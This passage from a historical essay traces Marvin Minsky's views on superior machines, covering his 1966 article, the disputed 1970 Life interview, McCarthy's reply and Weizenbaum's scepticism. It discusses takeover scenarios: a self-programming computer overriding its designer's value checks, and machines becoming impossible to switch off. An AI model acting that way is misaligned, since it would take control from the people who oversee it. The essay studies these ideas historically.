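Minsky's theorems are still true of the machines they describe, and today's neural networks do not refute them. These networks also differ somewhat from the ones he abandoned. He had hoped that randomly wired circuits would organise themselves, whereas engineers now design the layers and train them towards a goal. His case for machine minds never depended on how the machine was built. A network of simple units that understand nothing is as good an example of his general claim as a program like Evans's.

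Something like his society may even have appeared inside the networks. DeepSeek-R1 and similar models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) found that this reasoning often resembles a debate between several points of view. When researchers rewarded simpler models only for correct answers, the models still became more conversational. Models trained first on dialogue also improved faster than those trained first on monologue. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) builds on this work and takes the result as a sign that good reasoning is social even within one mind.

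The resemblance to Minsky's theory is only partial, because he thought the parts of a mind were stupid. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) credits him with inspiring today's teams of AI agents, but calls those agents "genuine reasoners". Each voice in DeepSeek-R1's debates also comes from the whole network, so the debate resembles a committee of people more than a society of mindless parts.

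## What did Minsky say elsewhere about living beside superior machines?

Minsky said much more about the dangers of superior machines outside the profile than in it. He raised them in his own articles in 1966 and 1984. His most alarming statements were quoted by a Life magazine reporter between those years, but Minsky disowned at least part of that interview, so his articles are the better guide to what he thought.

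### Early forecasts and the 1966 article

Minsky began as an optimist. In 1961, when he was thirty-three, he said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence," according to Muehlhauser (2016), who collected old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. At a panel discussion that year, Minsky called it possible, though doubtful, that the IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. A 2015 smartphone is nearly three million times faster than the 704. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, replied to Minsky, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

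Five years later Minsky wrote the article "Artificial Intelligence" for a special issue of Scientific American on computing. At the end he explained how a program might improve itself. The magazine reprinted part of this passage fifty years later in *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. The program would need at least a rough understanding of how it solved problems and some ability to recognise improvements. Minsky saw no reason in principle why a machine could not have both. A machine with a model of its own workings could treat its weaknesses as another problem to solve. He had used the idea of a self-model a year earlier to explain why people get confused about their minds.

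Minsky wrote that the programs of 1966 were "not quite smart enough" to improve themselves, because they could only improve much simpler programs. Once programs could do better, he wrote, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". "Not quite" understated the gap, since in 1980 Berliner still did not know how to make a backgammon program adjust how it evaluated positions.

*The Mind of the Machine*, an essay on the social effects of computers, quotes sentences missing from the reprint. Minsky admitted in them that it was hard to say how close this threshold was. He then argued that it was unreasonable to expect machines to become "nearly as intelligent as we are and then stop", or to suppose that people could always compete with them. He left readers of the profile to draw that conclusion themselves.

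Minsky did not know whether people could keep some sort of control of such machines, "assuming that we would want to". Either way, he said, the presence of "intellectually superior beings" would utterly change what people did and hoped for. Unlike most people who worry about superior machines, he apparently did not take it for granted that humans should stay in charge.

In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, considered what to do if machines became smarter than people and began to take over. He thought this bridge was a long way off, "if we ever have to cross it at all". In 1967 Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

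### The Life article

On 20 November 1970 Life published Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot with a camera at the Stanford Research Institute. It quotes Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself and reach "genius level" in a few months, and a few months after that "its powers will be incalculable". Many other researchers told Darrach that this was somewhat wishful and that they needed 15 years, but he wrote that they all agreed the machine would come.

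Much of the rest is about losing control, and its reasoning holds up better than the timetable. People would come to depend on computers to run the economy and perhaps the armed forces. A cautious designer could program such a computer to test each important decision for its value to human beings, but a computer that writes its own programs could also write one that overrode the test. Darrach adds that this would require only "computer creativity overcoming external restraints", not malice. Minsky's group at MIT also expected that a computer able to program other computers would soon lead to one that could design a machine better than itself, and so on indefinitely. "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control," Minsky said.

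Darrach asked why nobody could simply unplug the machine. Minsky answered that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy would be "like cutting off its food supply", and that the Russians, about three years behind in AI, would then have the Americans at their mercy. In this scenario the off switch still works, but people depend on the machine too heavily to use it, so the argument doesn't require superhuman intelligence. In 1970 the telephone network, the power grids and the airlines already relied on computers.

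He and Papert therefore wanted the problem of control solved before anyone put computers in charge of systems a society needs to survive. If the computers got control, Minsky said, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed. "If we're lucky," he added, "they might decide to keep us as pets."

He also told Darrach that he had warned the Pentagon, which paid for most AI research, "again and again" that this was dangerous territory. Yet he did not seem to regret the prospect. When Darrach asked whether evolution in circuits had replaced evolution in living tissue, Minsky smiled and asked why not, since people's brains were only computers "made out of meat".

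### Did Minsky really say these things?

Darrach was a careless reporter at best. He calls Alan Turing "Ronald", misspells the name of the robot Shakey throughout, and says it was ready to explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth. Muehlhauser, citing Daniel Crevier's history of AI, notes that Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor.

Darrach's opening scene, in which he watches Shakey push a block off a platform, is also doubtful. The robot had done this in a test in October 1969, but Bertram Raphael, one of the project's leaders, told the historian Pamela McCorduck that his team never demonstrated anything for Darrach because they were changing computers at the time. Raphael also complained of direct quotations that were "imaginary or completely out of context".

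Minsky also complained, and McCorduck reports that he wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations in the article. Crevier says he "vehemently denied" the three-to-eight-year forecast when he saw it in print. In an interview in David Stork's 1997 book about the computer in "2001", Minsky called the forecast "made up". Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal, so it is unclear which of the other quotations Minsky rejected.

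The timetable is the least believable part. Three years earlier, Minsky had written that it would take a generation. Darrach himself reported that Minsky and Papert had just begun a two-year attempt to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert said it took a page of instructions to tell the machine that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch. Anyone working on that problem would have had to be very optimistic to expect a machine capable of office politics by 1973.

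Even the other researchers' estimate of 15 years looks unrepresentative. In a 1972 survey of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42 per cent expected them to take more than 50. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* names Minsky among the people who pointed to the dangers of AI and adds that, to its authors' knowledge, none of them ever called superintelligent AI imminent. That can be true of Minsky only if he did not give the timetable Darrach attributed to him.

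The remarks about control are much more credible, because they closely follow what Minsky himself wrote in 1966. The line about pets rests on Darrach's word alone. American Heritage (2001) gives a bleaker version, without a source, in which Minsky announced in about 1967 that "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets". This fits badly with his real 1967 forecast, printed beside it, which allowed a generation. Quite possibly somebody misremembered the Life article.

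Minsky may also have said wild things without meaning them. Before the science journalist John Horgan visited him in 1993, a former associate begged Horgan to ask Minsky whether he was serious, and added, "if he doesn't say it three times you shouldn't use it". In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, Horgan (2026) describes how hard it was to tell. Minsky said that people would soon create machines that could surpass them as scientists. When Horgan objected that this would be machine science, not human science, Minsky called him a racist. Horgan saw no irony in his face. Minsky then said that humans were "dressed up chimpanzees" who should devote themselves to creating beings smarter than themselves. If he meant this, he also meant his 1966 remark about whether people would want control.

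### McCarthy's obedient machines

In September 1976 John McCarthy commented on a paper by Minsky about the progress and prospects of AI. Minsky had promised to discuss the problems AI might bring, but McCarthy complained that Minsky had only recounted the opinions of science-fiction writers.

McCarthy thought that such writers were poor guides because a story needs a conflict between roughly equal opponents, in which one person's effort decides the outcome. The writers also have to keep their characters from having an idea until the climax, although most people would have thought of it years before. He wrote that there would be real dangers, but different ones.

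He discussed HAL, the computer in "2001", and pointed out that a program that gives advice is very different from one that can act. Nobody should let a program they do not understand act where it could cause a disaster. Even when a program only gives advice, people can use it as a source of ideas or follow it blindly. McCarthy also saw no reason to give machines human motives. People forget why they adopted a goal and pursue it anyway, and they change their plans for the next five years when they are tired. He preferred a machine that obeys its user and gives a full picture of the consequences of every course of action it considers, which seemed to him "attainable and appropriate".

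The proposal is sensible, but it relies on the user being able to understand everything the machine predicts. A machine that predicts far more than a person can follow has to leave most of it out, and the user must then trust its choice of what to include. People may also ignore McCarthy's advice and give machines the power to act. Darrach's experts had expected the Defense Department to do this to save time and money.

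### The sceptics' case

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that such machines were coming at all. In October 1983 he reviewed *The Fifth Generation* for The New York Review of Books, in an essay titled "The Computer in Your Future". In the book, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck urged Americans to match a Japanese programme to build intelligent computers.

Weizenbaum criticized the field for a boast that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made in 1958. They had written that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in the "visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Weizenbaum called this ambition "as absurd today as it was twenty-five years ago". He did not mention Minsky, though the Life forecast would have supported his criticism at least as well.

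A missed date is good evidence against a forecaster but weak evidence that nobody can ever build the machine. Weizenbaum's better argument was that believers in unlimited AI had to assume that people could describe every aspect of human life precisely enough to program it. He did not think they could. Large neural networks have since avoided much of this difficulty by learning from examples, and his complaint about boasting has held up better than the word "absurd".

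He was also less afraid of machines taking control than of people giving it up. In their book, Feigenbaum and McCorduck had imagined a robot companion for the old that never tires of their stories. Weizenbaum saw this as part of a "Faustian bargain", in which people get conveniences and surrender the right to decide their own values. In an exchange of letters that December, Feigenbaum and McCorduck said that the robot was an obvious joke. Weizenbaum answered that somebody would build it anyway, and that it fitted naturally into the world the rest of the book described.

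### The "True Names" afterword

A year later Minsky himself brought up Faust in a draft afterword to Vernor Vinge's "True Names", a story about computer hackers who meet in a simulated world and face a mysterious opponent called the Mailman. Minsky (1984), in *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, dated 1 October, began with the hope he had described to Bernstein, that programs would write other programs. Now they would work from gestures and examples as well as words.

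This time he also warned that anyone who lets a servant choose how to reach a goal may find out too late that the servant has misunderstood it, and that the danger grows with the number of methods the servant can choose from. One of his examples was W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for two hundred pounds without ruling out any way of getting it, and receive it as compensation for the death of their son. Berliner had met the same fault on a smaller scale when his formula for reducing suffering gave suicide as the answer.

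Minsky thought that stating a wish more carefully might not solve the problem, because people deceive themselves when they say that they know what they want and only lack the words for it. That claim assumes a pure self with clear wishes, whereas in his theory the mind consists of many parts with different aims. A perfectly accurate statement of what a person wants might therefore be full of conflicts, which the machine would still have to settle. Minsky concluded from the limits of description that AI could be dangerous if it succeeded, while Weizenbaum had concluded from them that it would fall short.

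He called the last danger "the ultimate risk". In his view, people would be tempted to build programs that pursue goals and keep making themselves more powerful, partly to gain power and partly to avoid having to decide what they themselves want. He suggested that a person offered three wishes by a genie might well begin with "Tell me, please, what is it that I want the most!" "The slightest accident of careless design" could lead such powerful machines to put their own goals ahead of human ones.

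Minsky illustrated this with more science fiction, which McCarthy would not have liked. But McCarthy's complaint applies only partly to one of the stories, Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", because the robots mean well and the two sides are far from equal. The robots protect people from harm so thoroughly that people have almost nothing left to do. The argument about wishes does not depend on the stories. It is weaker on how often things would go wrong, because people also misunderstand each other's instructions all the time and usually correct the mistake. Minsky's worry applies where the machine acts too fast or too powerfully for anyone to correct it, and he did not try to estimate how likely that was.

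Minsky did not think the danger was close. In an after-dinner speech in 1985, which covered many of the same topics as the afterword, he said that the real reason to be sceptical of AI was that it could not eat with a fork, dress itself or walk across a room. The web page *MarvinMinskySpeaks* preserves parts of the speech, including his remark that nobody had "the foggiest idea" how such things were programmed.

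### Why the profile is milder

Bernstein does not mention the Life forecast, although its eight years had run out in 1978 and it would have been an obvious thing to ask about. He also does not report that Minsky feared losing control of the machines. Minsky probably still had that fear, since he published warnings before and after the profile. We can only guess why the profile's tone is milder.

The Life article may have made him careful. When another interviewer asked him in 1981 when a truly intelligent machine would arrive, he quoted McCarthy's answer, "four to 400 years", a range so wide that it is close to a refusal to answer. The interview may have appeared in Computerworld on 21 December 1981, a week after the profile, since Muehlhauser, who found the article, lists that issue among his sources. Minsky later said he had held the same view in 1970, though he was recalling it a quarter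 of a century afterward. The field had also become more cautious. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts still discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect. By 1982, according to American Heritage, Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems "science has ever undertaken".

The two reporters also wanted different things. Darrach wanted a frightening story, and he ended it with a researcher who promised to side with intelligent life, human or machine, if it came to a fight. Bernstein was writing about an old acquaintance whom he called "one of nature's originals", and thirty years later he remembered how much he had enjoyed writing the profile. If Minsky told Bernstein that the Life quotation was invented, Bernstein had little reason to embarrass him with it.

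Bernstein's profile also had little room for the far future because its subject was Minsky's life and work. The afterword accompanied a story about a hidden, very powerful opponent inside a computer network, so the danger was hard to avoid discussing there.
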